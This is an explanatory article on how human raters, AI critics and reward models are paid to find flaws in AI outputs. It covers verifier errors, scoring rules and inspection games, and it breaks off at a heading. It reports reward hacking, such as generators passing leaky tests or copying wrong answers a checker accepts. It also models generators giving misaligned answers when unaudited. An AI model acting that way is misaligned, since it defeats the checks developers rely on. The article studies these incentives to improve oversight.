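# Incentives for finding flaws in AI outputs: how human raters, AI critics and reward models are paid to look

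## What evaluators, critics and reward models do in training

Developers finish training a large language model by using judgments of its outputs. The model writes an answer, a person or a program rates it, and a learning algorithm adjusts the model to make highly rated kinds of answer more likely. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey, describes a wide range of these methods as versions of this loop. People also need such judgments after training, when deciding whether to rely on an output.

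The generator is the model that writes the output. An evaluator judges that output, and can be a paid human rater, a set of tests or another AI model. A flaw is anything that makes the output worse by the standard the evaluator has to apply. Finding flaws takes time, attention or computation, and how much of these an evaluator uses depends on the reward for using them.

### One program through the loop

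Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The generator's program sorts the list and returns the element in the middle position. This works for lists of odd length, but for the list 1, 2, 3, 4 it returns 3 instead of 2.5. The evaluator is a set of three tests that all use lists of odd length, so the program passes and earns a reward of 1. Three is a realistic number of tests. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) reports an average of 3.1 tests per task in MBPP, a public collection of short Python problems.

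What the reward does next depends on the generator's other attempts. In a common family of training methods, which Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, describe, the generator makes several attempts at the same task and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward $r_i$ with those of the whole group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

The result $A_i$ is the attempt's advantage. The update makes such an attempt more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose that of eight attempts, three are correct, two have the even-length bug, and three crash. If the evaluator also tried a list of four numbers, only the three correct programs would pass. Each would get an advantage of +1.29, and each of the other five would get −0.77. With only the odd-length tests, the two buggy programs pass too. They get +0.77,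 the same as the correct programs, which are now reinforced less strongly.

The update therefore makes the generator more likely to write the missed bug again. The effect can be worse than in this example, because sometimes every attempt that passes is wrong and the update reinforces only wrong programs. Zhang trained three small models on MBPP's own tests and rechecked the results with about a hundred extra tests per task. In 12 to 14% of the groups where at least one attempt passed MBPP's tests, every attempt that passed them failed the extra tests. Some of those failures were due to faults in the extra tests. For one of the models, Zhang audited all 2,821 programs that were rewarded but failed the extra tests, and confirmed that 48% had real bugs.

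Compared with the crashing programs, then, the buggy median becomes more frequent. Compared with the correct one, it depends. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out the condition for an evaluator that never rejects a correct output. Let $p$ be the probability that the evaluator accepts an output, and $q$ the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. Training pushes $p$ up, and $q$ does not appear in the reward at all. The generator is correct with probability $p(1-q)$, so if acceptance climbs from 50% to 60% while $q$ goes from 20% to 40%, the reward has risen and correctness has dropped from 40% to 36%. The wrong share $q$ grows exactly when

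$$(\bar s_H-\bar s_G)\cdot(\bar s_G-\bar s_N)+q\,\lVert \bar s_H-\bar s_G\rVert^2 > 0$$

where $\bar s_G$, $\bar s_H$ and $\bar s_N$ are the directions in which the generator's parameters would have to move to make correct, wrongly accepted and rejected outputs more likely. The second term is never negative and increases with $q$ if the directions stay put, so accepted errors feed on their own share. The first term can have either sign. It is positive if whatever separates correct programs from rejected ones is even more typical of the buggy ones (in the median case, perhaps, a habit of very short code that sorts and indexes). If learning to pass also means learning to handle even lengths, it is negative and can outweigh the other.

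Experiments have found both outcomes. In a language-model experiment by Moya and colleagues, the evaluator accepted 99.4% of the trained model's answers, though only 2.2% were correct. Cheating was very easy in that set-up because the evaluator checked only the last two digits of an answer, and each prompt contained a wrong answer with the right last two digits that the model could copy. In Zhang's runs, where the gaps in the tests were natural, the share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests did not grow over 400 training steps. Nor did it grow over 800 steps in a follow-up with two of the three models, though for one of these the follow-up could easily have missed a rise of a few points. In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) conclude that the most important factor is whether the generator can learn to trigger the evaluator's mistake, ahead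 of how often the mistake happens at the start.

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, trace it to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Any reward a developer can compute is a proxy for what the developer wants. Early in training the two rise together, but strong optimization then finds outputs that score well and aren't what the developer wants. Researchers differ on how broadly to apply the term. Moya and colleagues call every wrong output that the evaluator accepts a hack. The Qwen Team, in *The Verification Horizon* (2026), reserve the term for a generator that actively exploits a leak, for instance by fetching the official fix from the internet, and treat a program that passes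 because the tests check too little as an ordinary error. By that definition the median function is not a hack, but the learning algorithm reinforces it equally whether or not it counts as one.

### Where the scores come from

The three tests are an example of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which means training on answers that can be checked. A program computes the reward by comparing a final answer with an answer key or by running code against tests. Much of the literature calls this program a verifier.

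Most of what people want from a language model has no answer key, so reinforcement learning from human feedback asks people to compare pairs of outputs and pick the better one. Developers then fit a reward model to these choices, which gives each output a score. The usual assumption is that a rater prefers output $a$ to output $b$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-(r_a-r_b)})$, where $r_a$ and $r_b$ are the two scores. Developers then train the generator to produce outputs that score well, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes reward models as proxy objectives for this reason. A rater who overlooks the even-length bug therefore affects more than one program, because the comparison trains the reward model to score similar code highly, including code that no person reads.

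Training on AI feedback replaces the human rater with an AI judge, a language model prompted or trained to give a verdict on an output. This costs far less than human rating, but the reward inherits the judge's blind spots, as Wang and colleagues point out. Developers can fit a reward model to the judge's verdicts or use the verdicts directly as rewards. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) uses them directly, with a language model that reasons before it scores.

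A critic is a model that describes flaws. For the median function, it might produce a sentence ("for lists of even length this returns the upper of the two middle values") or a failing test, such as the list 1, 2, 3, 4 with the expected answer 2.5. Readers can check a claim about a specific bug but not a score of 0.3, so critics can be rewarded in ways that would make no sense for bare scores.

These evaluators err in different directions. Gupta and Joshi cite a study on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, in which a rule-based answer checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model used as the checker rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Test suites tend to err by accepting wrong answers, as does the median example, but there are exceptions, such as a reward model that rejected 39.2% of correct answers and accepted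 only 2.0% of wrong ones. Human evaluators also accept wrong answers, and according to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), they do so more often when training on human feedback has made a model more persuasive.

### Counting what an evaluator catches

*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) has real numbers for programs much like the median function: MBPP solutions with a single edit that breaks them. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct, a small coding model, called 62% of the buggy programs buggy and 71% of the correct ones correct. Suppose it judges 100 programs of which 20 have a bug. Rounded to whole programs, the result is:

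| | Evaluator reports a bug | Evaluator reports no bug | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program has a bug | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Program has no bug | 23 | 57 | 80 |
| Total | 35 | 65 | 100 |

Prevalence is the share of outputs that contain a flaw, here 20%. Recall is the share of real flaws that the evaluator reports, here 12 of 20, or 60%. Precision is the share of reported flaws that are real, here 12 of 35, or 34%. The other 23 reports are false alarms. Papers on verifiable rewards use the opposite convention, in which a positive is an accepted output. Their "false positive" is therefore a missed flaw (a wrong output that the evaluator accepts), and their "false negative" is a false alarm (a correct output that it rejects).

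Precision depends heavily on prevalence, even if the evaluator does not change. An evaluator that flags 62% of buggy programs and passes 71% of bug-free ones would have a precision of 68% if half the programs had bugs, but about 10% if one in twenty did. Low prevalence also makes high accuracy possible without finding any bugs. When 5 programs in 100 are buggy, an evaluator that approves all 100 is right 95 times, with a recall of zero.

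The table also counts programs regardless of why the critic flagged them. If a critic flags the median function for supposedly crashing on negative numbers, the top left cell includes that as a catch, even though the function handles negative numbers without crashing and the real bug is still there.

Another useful number for training is the rate at which the evaluator accepts correct outputs minus the rate at which it accepts flawed ones, which here is 71% minus 38%, or 0.33. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows theoretically that when an evaluator's errors are random, training eliminates wrong answers if this difference is positive, with the errors only slowing it down, and wrong answers come to dominate if it is negative. Even this rather poor evaluator would therefore be good enough for training if its errors were random, but that is a strong assumption. Gupta and Joshi cite a model whose training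 collapsed at a difference of 0.4. The errors of a fixed test suite also aren't random, since three odd-length tests, for example, always accept the buggy median.

### Paying for a search that nobody sees

Moya and colleagues prove that, in general, a developer cannot spot accepted errors from the training logs. If the evaluator gives the same rewards when every accepted program is right as when some are wrong, training leaves the same record in both cases, and no monitor that reads only the record can tell them apart. Somebody has to check the outputs again, more carefully, though not all of them. In the digit experiment, true labels for a quarter of the accepted answers, together with a correction to the training update, brought correctness to 95.2%.

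Those labels were true by construction. A developer who buys labels has no such guarantee and faces a principal-agent problem: a principal pays an agent for work the principal cannot watch, so the pay has to depend on something the principal can see. The developer wants a careful search but sees only a report. "No bug found" looks the same from a rater who tried the median function on lists of length one, two and four as from a rater who glanced at it and clicked approve. If the developer pays per report, the second rater earns more per hour, while paying per reported bug gives a rater who has found nothing a reason to call something a bug. Developers can get more information, for instance by including programs whose bugs they already know, but they can still base pay only on what they observe. With an AI evaluator, they can at least measure how much computation it used, but not whether that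 computation went into checking.

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, a fund of over £15 million, lists economic and game theory among the areas it funds. Its *Economic Theory and Game Theory* treats alignment as a game between a human principal and an AI agent, one that differs from most of economics because training can change the AI's utility function in response to its earlier actions.

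For a human rater, an incentive is money, time saved, or standing, such as a good rating that brings in more work. For a model, a reward rule creates an incentive towards some behaviour if training on the rule makes that behaviour more likely. This definition doesn't assume that the model reasons about reward or knows that there is any. Zhang's results show why the definition is enough. For 9 of 11 recurring errors, the untrained models already produced the characteristic wrong output at least as often among their passing programs as the trained models did. Wrong programs were rewarded, but nothing in the runs suggests that any of the models had sought the reward.

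An evaluator's incentives can lead it to search too little or to report flaws that don't exist. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) compared training runs on the same software-repair tasks with either the original tests or stronger ones. By step 250, the generator had mastered 40.9% of the tasks under the original tests and 29.0% under the stronger ones, which rejected attempts that had previously earned full reward without fixing the bug. Harder tests can also introduce errors. Some of the generated tests in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) caught wrong programs but also failed correct ones, because they used inputs outside the specification or inputs so demanding that most correct solutions timed out.

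Missing a flaw seems to harm the generator's training more than reporting a false one. When Egashira and colleagues built consistent mistakes into the evaluator for an arithmetic task, rejecting right answers mostly delayed learning, while accepting wrong ones could stall it early or make it collapse. They tested only one task with fairly small models, and Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which rejecting right answers did lower final accuracy, from 54.5% to 51.8%. False reports also matter more when a person has to act on them. At the rates in the table, a programmer who follows up all 35 reports spends about two thirds of the effort on bugs that do not exist.

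## How a pay rule sets the effort spent on searching

For one evaluator judging one output, whether searching is worth it depends on three numbers. Let $q$ now be the prevalence of flaws, $d$ the chance that a search finds an existing flaw, and $c$ the cost of the search. For a person, $c$ is mostly time, and for an AI evaluator it is whatever the reward deducts for long reasoning. In the running example, 5% of programs have a flaw, and a search costs \$3 and finds an existing flaw 60% of the time. We also generously assume that a search never turns up a flaw that isn't there.

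### When a search pays for itself

Under a flat fee per output, evaluators earn the same whether or not they search, so searching leaves them \$3 worse off. Raising the fee doesn't change this. Conscience or fear of losing the work might lead them to search anyway, but neither is part of the pay rule.

Suppose instead that the developer pays $w$ for a correct verdict. As before, an evaluator who approves everything unread is right 95% of the time. A search adds the cases in which there is a flaw and the evaluator finds it, which are $qd$ = 3% of outputs. Searching therefore raises expected pay by $wqd$, and it is worthwhile if

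$$w > \frac{c}{qd}$$

With $w$ = \$10 the gain is 30 cents against a cost of \$3, so nobody searches. The fee has to reach \$100. (The formula holds while flaws are in the minority. Above 50%, the lazy answer becomes "flaw".)

A bounty $B$ for each confirmed flaw gives a gain of $qdB$, so its threshold is also \$100. What differs is the bill:

| Prevalence | Fee or bounty needed | Cost per output, fee for correct verdicts | Cost per output, bounty |
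|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | \$25 | \$23 | \$3 |
| 5% | \$100 | \$98 | \$3 |
| 1% | \$500 | \$498 | \$3 |
| 0.1% | \$5,000 | \$4,998 | \$3 |

An evaluator would earn most of the money in the third column even without opening the file. The bounty, $c/(qd)$, only covers the cost of searching, because it equals the average search cost per flaw found, which is about 33 searches at \$3 each. If a developer sets the bounty equal to the harm a missed flaw would do, the evaluator searches exactly when a search is worth its cost.

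The threshold bounty is proportional to $1/q$, so an evaluator offered a fixed bounty stops searching once outputs improve enough. With a bounty of \$150, this happens when prevalence falls below 3.3%. If evaluators have different costs, the slowest searchers drop out first. If the remaining flaws are also harder to find, $d$ falls too, and halving both $q$ and $d$ quadruples the bounty needed. These results assume that $q$ is fixed, but a generator may react to checking, and a developer can raise $q$ by planting flaws.

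A second search requires a larger bounty than the first. After one fruitless search, the chance that the program has a flaw falls to $q(1-d)/(1-qd)$, or 2.1%. If a second \$3 search would find 60% of what the first one missed, it is worthwhile only at a bounty above about \$243. A \$150 bounty therefore justifies only one search, which gives a recall of 60%, while two would give 84%.

People may search even less than this arithmetic predicts. In an experiment in *Choosing and Using Information in Evaluation Decisions* (2025), participants judging candidates could buy signals about them for five cents each, with \$6.50 at stake. An evaluator who maximized expected earnings would always have bought at least three signals. The participants bought fewer than three in 54% of cases and none in 25%. In about half of all cases, the next signal would have been worth more than 50 cents to them. They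 were not looking for flaws, but their behavior is a reason to treat the thresholds above as minimums.

### Flagging everything unread

If a flag is just the word "flawed", an evaluator can flag every program unread and collect the bounty on the 5% that do have a flaw. At $B$ = \$150 this earns \$7.50 per program for no work, while an honest search leaves \$1.50 after costs. The developer therefore needs a fine $F$ for each false alarm. Blind flagging then pays

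$$qB-(1-q)F$$

which is negative once $F$ exceeds $qB/(1-q)$, or about \$7.89.

In the example, a fine above \$6.32 is enough to make blind flagging pay the evaluator less than searching. But an evaluator whose search costs more than \$4.50 won't search at this bounty, and would flag everything until the fine passed \$7.89. The fine does not have to grow as flaws become rarer. If the bounty is set at its threshold, the fine needed is $c/(d(1-q))$, which stays close to \$5 even when the bounty is thousands of dollars.

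Fines also hit honest mistakes. Suppose that a search wrongly flags a share $f$ of clean outputs. With the fine at its minimum of $qB/(1-q)$, the gain from searching shrinks to $qB(d-f)$, so the bounty has to exceed

$$\frac{c}{q(d-f)}$$

The small coding model from *Honesty Is a Race* has a $d-f$ of 0.33, meaning its acceptance rate is 0.33 higher for correct programs than for buggy ones. An evaluator with the same gap and a search cost of \$3 would need a bounty of about \$182 and a fine of \$9.57. If $f$ is as large as $d$, no bounty makes searching worthwhile.

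Flagging outputs without reading them is much less attractive when evaluators must also say where the flaw is. If a blind guess names the right place with probability $g$ when there is a flaw, it pays $qgB-(1-qg)F$ on average. For a random line of a twenty-line program, $g$ is 5%, and at a \$150 bounty a fine of 38 cents is enough to deter guessing. An evaluator who knows where bugs tend to cluster might raise $g$ to 30%, which raises the fine needed to \$2.28. The developer has to charge the fine for each wrong claim, since otherwise the evaluator can list all twenty lines.

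Requiring a failing test is stricter than requiring a line number, because the developer can run the test. Someone could still try random lists on the median function without reading the code, but that is an effective way to search, since about half of such lists have even length. Requiring a location or a test also keeps the developer from paying for a wrong complaint about a program that has a different bug.

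### Paying for probabilities

A yes-or-no verdict doesn't show how sure the evaluator is, so the developer can instead ask for a probability $r$ that the output has a flaw and score it once the truth is known. A scoring rule is proper if, whatever the evaluator believes, reporting that belief gives the highest expected score. For example, the squared-error (or quadratic) rule awards $1-(r-x)^2$ points, where $x$ is 1 if there is a flaw and 0 if not.

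In the running example, an evaluator who doesn't search reports 5% and expects to lose $0.05 \times 0.95$ = 0.0475 points. One who searches finds a flaw in 3% of cases, reports 100% and loses nothing. In the other 97% the honest report is 2.1%, and the expected loss is about 0.0202 points. Averaged over both cases the loss is 0.0196, so the search gains

$$\frac{qd(1-q)^2}{1-qd}\approx 0.028 \text{ points}$$

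Each point has to be worth about \$107 to cover \$3. A proper scoring rule therefore doesn't solve the effort problem. It rewards evaluators for honestly reporting what they know, and an evaluator who hasn't looked can honestly report 5%.

Economists have studied which proper rule gives the strongest reason to look. Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020), in *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, let the forecaster either make an effort or not, keep every payment between zero and a cap, and maximize the expected gain from the effort. The best rule has a V-shaped expected score with its lowest point at the prior, here the prevalence. For a cap of 1 and a prior $q$ its gain is

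$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\max(r-q,\,0)]}{\max(q,\,1-q)}$$

where $r$ is the forecaster's belief after the effort. In the running example this comes to exactly $qd$, or 0.03. No rule with payments between zero and \$100 can make the search worth more than \$3 to an evaluator who cares only about average earnings.

*Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) gives the payments for this V-shaped rule. With a \$100 cap, a report above 5% earns \$100 if there is a flaw and nothing otherwise, and a report below 5% earns \$5.26 if the output is clean and nothing otherwise. These payments equal the \$100 bounty with the smallest fine that stops blind flagging, plus \$5.26 for every clean output, whatever the evaluator reports. The extra \$5.26 removes the need to collect fines without changing the incentive. It raises the cost to \$8 per output, still far below the \$98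 for correct verdicts.

In this example, the fee for correct verdicts and the V-shaped rule give the same incentive, and the squared-error rule comes close, because a successful search ends in certainty. The incentives differ more when a search only raises suspicion. For an evaluator as noisy as the small coding model, a flag at 5% prevalence means a 10% chance of a bug. Under the fee for correct verdicts, the best answer is then "no bug" with or without the flag, so searching doesn't raise expected pay, however large the fee. To make the search worthwhile, the V-shaped rule needs a cap of \$182, and the squared-error rule needs about \$2,600 per point because moving from 5% to 10% barely changes a squared error. Li and colleagues prove more generally that if the best rule achieves a gain of $v$, the squared-error rule may achieve as little as $v^2$.

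A weakness of the V-shaped rule is that the developer must know the prevalence. Li and colleagues show that an error of $\epsilon$ in the prior reduces the incentive by at most $3\epsilon$. That loss is minor when the incentive is large, but here the whole incentive is 0.03, so an error of one percentage point matters. If the developer believes prevalence is 4%, a correct "clean" report earns only \$4.17, an evaluator who hasn't looked does better by flagging everything, and the search is worth \$1.96 instead of \$3. Guessing 6% leaves the search worth \$3 in this example, so it is safer to err high, at least while searches produce no false alarms.

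The squared-error rule needs no estimate of prevalence, and Li and colleagues prove that its worst-case performance is within a constant factor of the best possible among rules of this kind. *Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge* (2021) also finds that the quadratic and logarithmic rules are optimal in some settings where the payer only partly knows how the forecaster learns, though the limit in those settings is on expected payment.

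### How well the theory fits flaw-finding

Other models let the forecaster choose how much to learn. In *Optimal Forecasting Incentives* (Osband, 1989), an expert refines a forecast at a constant cost per unit of precision, and the payer can verify neither the cost nor the precision. Experts differ in skill, and the payer can either offer contracts that lead them to sort themselves or make them compete. Osband finds competition much more valuable than self-sorting.

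Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg (2020), in *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision*, study a coin of unknown bias. The expert can flip it any number of times today at a cost of $c$ per flip, and is scored on a forecast of tomorrow's flip. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, gives the result in full. Let $G(x)$ be the expected score of an expert who believes the probability is $x$. After $n$ flips, one more raises the expected score by roughly $x(1-x)G''(x)/(2n^2)$, and the expert stops when this falls to $c$. As flips become cheap, the expected squared error approaches

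$$\sqrt{2c}\int_0^1\sqrt{\frac{x(1-x)}{G''(x)}}\,dx$$

The typical error therefore shrinks with the fourth root of the cost, so halving it takes about sixteen times the pay. The integral ranks scoring rules once they are on a common scale. If the aim is to minimize squared error, a rule that scores $-\sqrt{(1-x)/x}$, where $x$ is the probability given to what actually happened, is very close to the best. The logarithmic rule is very close to the best for the fourth power of the error, and the squared-error rule only for much higher powers, such as the sixteenth. The first two rules put no lower limit on the score, so an evaluator who reports a 0% chance of a flaw and is wrong would owe an infinite amount. Neither rule can be used with real payments unless it is modified.

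The coin model suits an evaluator who estimates how often a program fails by running it on random inputs, where each run adds a little evidence. It suits the search for a single rare bug less well, because its expert starts out thinking every bias equally likely, and because much of such a search reveals nothing until the evaluator finds the bug. The all-or-nothing effort in Li and colleagues' model is closer to this kind of search.

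Both models also assume that the truth becomes known. Tomorrow's coin flip settles the forecast, and in Li and colleagues' main application, students grading each other's work, the instructor knows the true grade. But when no one reports a flaw in an AI output, often nobody knows whether it has one. Li and colleagues note that if the instructor checks only some submissions, the incentive falls in proportion to the share checked. A developer who learns the truth about one output in ten would have to raise the \$100 cap to \$1,000 to keep the same incentive. A bounty with a fine avoids this, because the developer only has to check the outputs that the evaluator flagged.

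Few people would treat a 3% chance of \$100 as equal to \$3, but most of this literature assumes that the evaluator cares only about average earnings. Liu and Saona model an evaluator with a constant dislike of risk. By their formulas, if the evaluator values a coin flip for \$100 at \$38, the V-shaped rule above, with its rare large prize, makes the search worth only \$2.01, so the evaluator doesn't search. The strongest rule under the same cap pays \$100 for a correct verdict, \$91 for a false alarm and nothing for a missed flaw. This makes the search worth \$4.86, because searching now protects the evaluator against losing the fee. The rule is expensive, at about \$98 per output, because Liu and Saona limit the largest payment and not the average one.

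A developer who doesn't know how much the evaluator dislikes risk has fewer pay rules to choose from. Liu and Saona prove that the only useful rules that keep evaluators honest however much they dislike risk pay one amount if the outcome reported as more likely occurs and a lower amount if it doesn't. This is the same as the fee for correct verdicts, which gives the noisy evaluator no reason to search. Their survey of the field mentions an alternative: randomizing over fixed prizes, so that a better report raises the chance of winning the same prize, can elicit exact probabilities.

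### Severity weights, duplicates and caps

Bounties can vary with the severity of the flaw. The 5% might consist of 4% minor flaws and 1% severe ones. If one search finds both kinds equally well, only the total expected payment matters, so \$50 for a minor flaw and \$300 for a severe one give the same expected \$3 as a uniform \$100. If each kind requires its own \$3 search, the bounty must be at least \$125 for minor flaws and \$500 for severe ones. With a smaller bounty for severe flaws, the evaluator looks only for minor ones. Li and colleagues similarly conclude that a good rule rewards student graders more for spotting rarer mistakes.

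Weighting pay by severity also creates a reason to exaggerate. With bounties of \$125 for a minor flaw and \$500 for a severe one, and nothing for a claim the developer rejects, calling a minor flaw severe earns more on average if the developer accepts the exaggeration more than a quarter of the time.

An evaluator may have to judge several criteria at once. *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (2025) gives the example of a rubric for proofs that covers statement correctness, proof correctness and clarity. If the evaluator's pay is based on the average of the scores for each criterion, and a careful reading usually settles only one of the three, two thirds of the pay depends on criteria about which the evaluator learned nothing. Li and colleagues prove that averaging can weaken the incentive in proportion to the number of criteria. They propose letting the evaluator choose, after reading, which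 criterion to be scored on. The best rule of this kind always achieves at least an eighth of the largest possible incentive. However, it gives the evaluator no reason to keep looking after one good find, so it is better suited to checking whether an output is flawed than to listing all its flaws.

Duplicate reports change the arithmetic again. Suppose that two evaluators search independently and only the first to report a flaw earns the bounty. Each expects $qd(1-d/2)B$, which raises the threshold from \$100 to \$143. With $n$ evaluators it is

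$$B > \frac{nc}{q\,(1-(1-d)^n)}$$

or \$303 for five, who together would find 99% of the flaws. If all five tend to notice the same flaws, the threshold is closer to \$500 and recall stays near 60%. Paying \$100 to everyone who reports the flaw costs the developer the same on average as paying only the first at these thresholds, but then one evaluator can search and pass the answer to the others. A single evaluator can also submit the even-length bug twice, once with a list of two numbers and once with a list of four, unless the developer pays per underlying defect.

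When pay is capped, evaluators search only if flaws are common enough. If the most they can earn per output is $M$, a search is worth at most $qdM$ to an evaluator who cares about average earnings, so the prevalence $q$ has to exceed $c/(dM)$. For a \$50 cap, this minimum is 10%.

Limits on total pay across many outputs cause a subtler problem. *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (2022) considers adding up the scores from separate tasks and keeping the total between zero and a budget. The combined rule may not be proper even if every separate score is. Suppose an evaluator checks a batch of twenty programs for a \$150 bounty per flaw and an \$8 fine per false alarm, and total pay cannot go below zero. Flagging all twenty unread would lose \$2 on average if the developer could collect every fine. With the floor at zero it earns about \$56, because the evaluator loses nothing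 on a batch with no flaws or one flaw and is paid well for a batch with two or more. Searching all twenty honestly earns \$30 after costs. A developer can remove the advantage of flagging everything by paying a base fee of \$8 for each program, which the evaluator forfeits for a false alarm on that program.

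## The game between a generator and its auditor

The calculations so far treated the prevalence of flaws as fixed. But a generator in training writes fewer flawed outputs if an auditor (an evaluator that can choose whether to check an output) often catches them, and an auditor in training checks less often if it rarely finds anything. Game theorists call this an inspection game, in which one player decides whether to break a rule and an inspector decides whether to spend resources on an inspection. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) traces the field to analyses of arms control in the 1960s.

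### Penalties that change only the inspections

Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, uses the example of drivers and police. Drivers gain $g$ by speeding if the police are not enforcing the limit, and lose $l$ by speeding if they are. The police gain $v$ by enforcing the limit if drivers speed, and lose $u$ by enforcing it if drivers don't. If all four numbers are positive, one side can always do better by changing what it does. Drivers slow down when the police enforce the limit, the police then stop enforcing it, and the drivers speed up again. In the only equilibrium, both sides act at random. Drivers speed and police enforce with probabilities

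$$\frac{u}{u+v}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{g}{g+l}$$

respectively. A higher fine raises $l$, which appears only in the formula for enforcement. The police therefore enforce the limit less often, and drivers speed as much as before. Rewarding drivers for keeping to the limit has the same effect. Tsebelis calls it the Robinson Crusoe fallacy to treat an opponent who reacts as if it were the weather.

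This result requires that the fine doesn't affect the police's own payoffs. If the police kept the fines, a higher fine would also raise $v$, and drivers would speed less. The result also requires each player to randomize at exactly the rate that leaves the other indifferent, as *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) points out. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, uses the term "strategic incentive effect" for the prediction that each side's incentives change only the other side's behavior. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, review laboratory experiments with people that only partly support this prediction. Higher penalties reduced inspections, but offenders also responded to the penalties more than the equilibrium predicts.

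Another assumption is that neither side can commit to a strategy in advance. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) studies an inspector who has to spread a limited number of inspections over a larger number of periods. If the inspector can commit to the equilibrium's random schedule, the other player obeys the rules while any inspections remain, and the inspector is better off.

In Tsebelis's equilibrium, rewarding inspectors for catches raises $v$ and reduces speeding. If an inspector can commit to an inspection rate, however, the reward can increase violations, because the inspector can choose between deterring violations and profiting from catching them. Suppose that inspecting 30% of the time is just enough to deter every violation, and that each violation lowers the inspector's payoff by 0.2, whether or not it is caught. If the inspector inspects slightly less often, every violation happens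 and almost 30% are caught. This benefits the inspector if 0.3 times the reward for a catch exceeds 0.2, so the inspector deters all violations when the reward is 0.5 but allows them all when it is 1.

### The payoffs of generator and auditor

Agarwal and colleagues apply the inspection game to training. For a given prompt, let $p_{\text{align}}$ be the probability that the generator's answer is aligned, meaning that it does what the developer wants, and $p_{\text{audit}}$ the probability that the auditor audits it. The generator earns $r_A$, or the lower amount $r_M$ if an audit finds the answer misaligned. A misaligned answer also earns it an extra $\Omega$, which represents whatever in its training favors persuasive wrong answers. The auditor loses $r_{\text{audit}}$ on every audit, but gains $r_{\text{catch}}$ if the audited answer is misaligned and loses a further $r_{\text{fp}}$ if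 it is aligned.

Two margins determine which way each side moves:

$$I_1 = p_{\text{audit}}(r_A - r_M) - \Omega$$

$$I_2 = (1-p_{\text{align}})\,r_{\text{catch}} - p_{\text{align}}\,r_{\text{fp}} - r_{\text{audit}}$$

The generator gains from being aligned if $I_1$ is positive, and the auditor gains from auditing if $I_2$ is positive. The auditor in this model decides whether to audit without looking at the answer, so $I_2$ equals the pay for flagging every output unread, from the previous section, minus the cost of an audit, with $r_{\text{catch}}$ as the bounty and $r_{\text{fp}}$ as the fine.

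Agarwal and colleagues assume that $\Omega$ is positive but smaller than $r_A - r_M$, that the auditor gains more from a catch than it loses by auditing, and that auditing an aligned answer gives it a net loss. Under these conditions the game has no pure equilibrium, in which neither side randomizes. If the generator is always misaligned, the auditor does better by auditing, but if the auditor always audits, the generator does better by being aligned. Once the generator is always aligned, every audit loses $r_{\text{audit}} + r_{\text{fp}}$, so the auditor stops, and the generator can then gain $\Omega$ by giving misaligned answers.

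The developer would most like an aligned generator that needs no audits, but this outcome is an equilibrium only if $\Omega$ is zero. An aligned generator with constant audits is an equilibrium only if the developer at least covers the auditor's costs when audits find nothing.

The mixed equilibrium is

$$p_{\text{align}}^* = \frac{r_{\text{catch}} - r_{\text{audit}}}{r_{\text{catch}} + r_{\text{fp}}}, \qquad p_{\text{audit}}^* = \frac{\Omega}{r_A - r_M}$$

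Suppose that $r_{\text{catch}}$ = 1, $r_{\text{audit}}$ = 0.2, $r_{\text{fp}}$ = 0.6, $\Omega$ = 0.3 and $r_A - r_M$ = 1. Half of the answers are then aligned, and the auditor audits 30% of them. Changing one number at a time gives:

| Change | Aligned | Audited | Misaligned and unaudited |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 30% | 35% |
| Double the reward gap $r_A - r_M$ | 50% | 15% | 43% |
| Halve the temptation $\Omega$ | 50% | 15% | 43% |
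| Double $r_{\text{catch}}$ | 69% | 30% | 22% |
| Halve $r_{\text{fp}}$ | 62% | 30% | 27% |
| Halve $r_{\text{audit}}$ | 56% | 30% | 31% |

A heavier penalty for the generator leaves the developer with more undetected misaligned answers, because the auditor checks half as often. Even making misalignment less tempting has this effect. Only the auditor's payoffs change how often the generator is aligned, and high alignment is expensive to reach this way. An alignment rate of $p$ requires

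$$r_{\text{catch}} = \frac{r_{\text{audit}} + p\,r_{\text{fp}}}{1-p}$$

which is 15.4 for 95% and 79.4 for 99%. As with the bounty in the previous section, the reward needed grows roughly in inverse proportion to the share of flawed answers.

These figures assume that an audit always reveals the truth. In an extension of the model, the verdict comes from a judge that makes mistakes. Suppose this judge is as noisy as the small coding model in *Honesty Is a Race*, which called 62% of buggy programs and 29% of correct ones buggy. The audit rate then has to rise from 30% to 91% to keep the generator indifferent, and alignment falls from 50% to 36%. If $r_{\text{catch}}$ goes above about 2.2, the auditor gains by auditing everything, because it earns enough from aligned answers that the judge wrongly flags. The generator is then always aligned, but it is still punished for 29% of its answers.

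### Why training does not settle at the equilibrium

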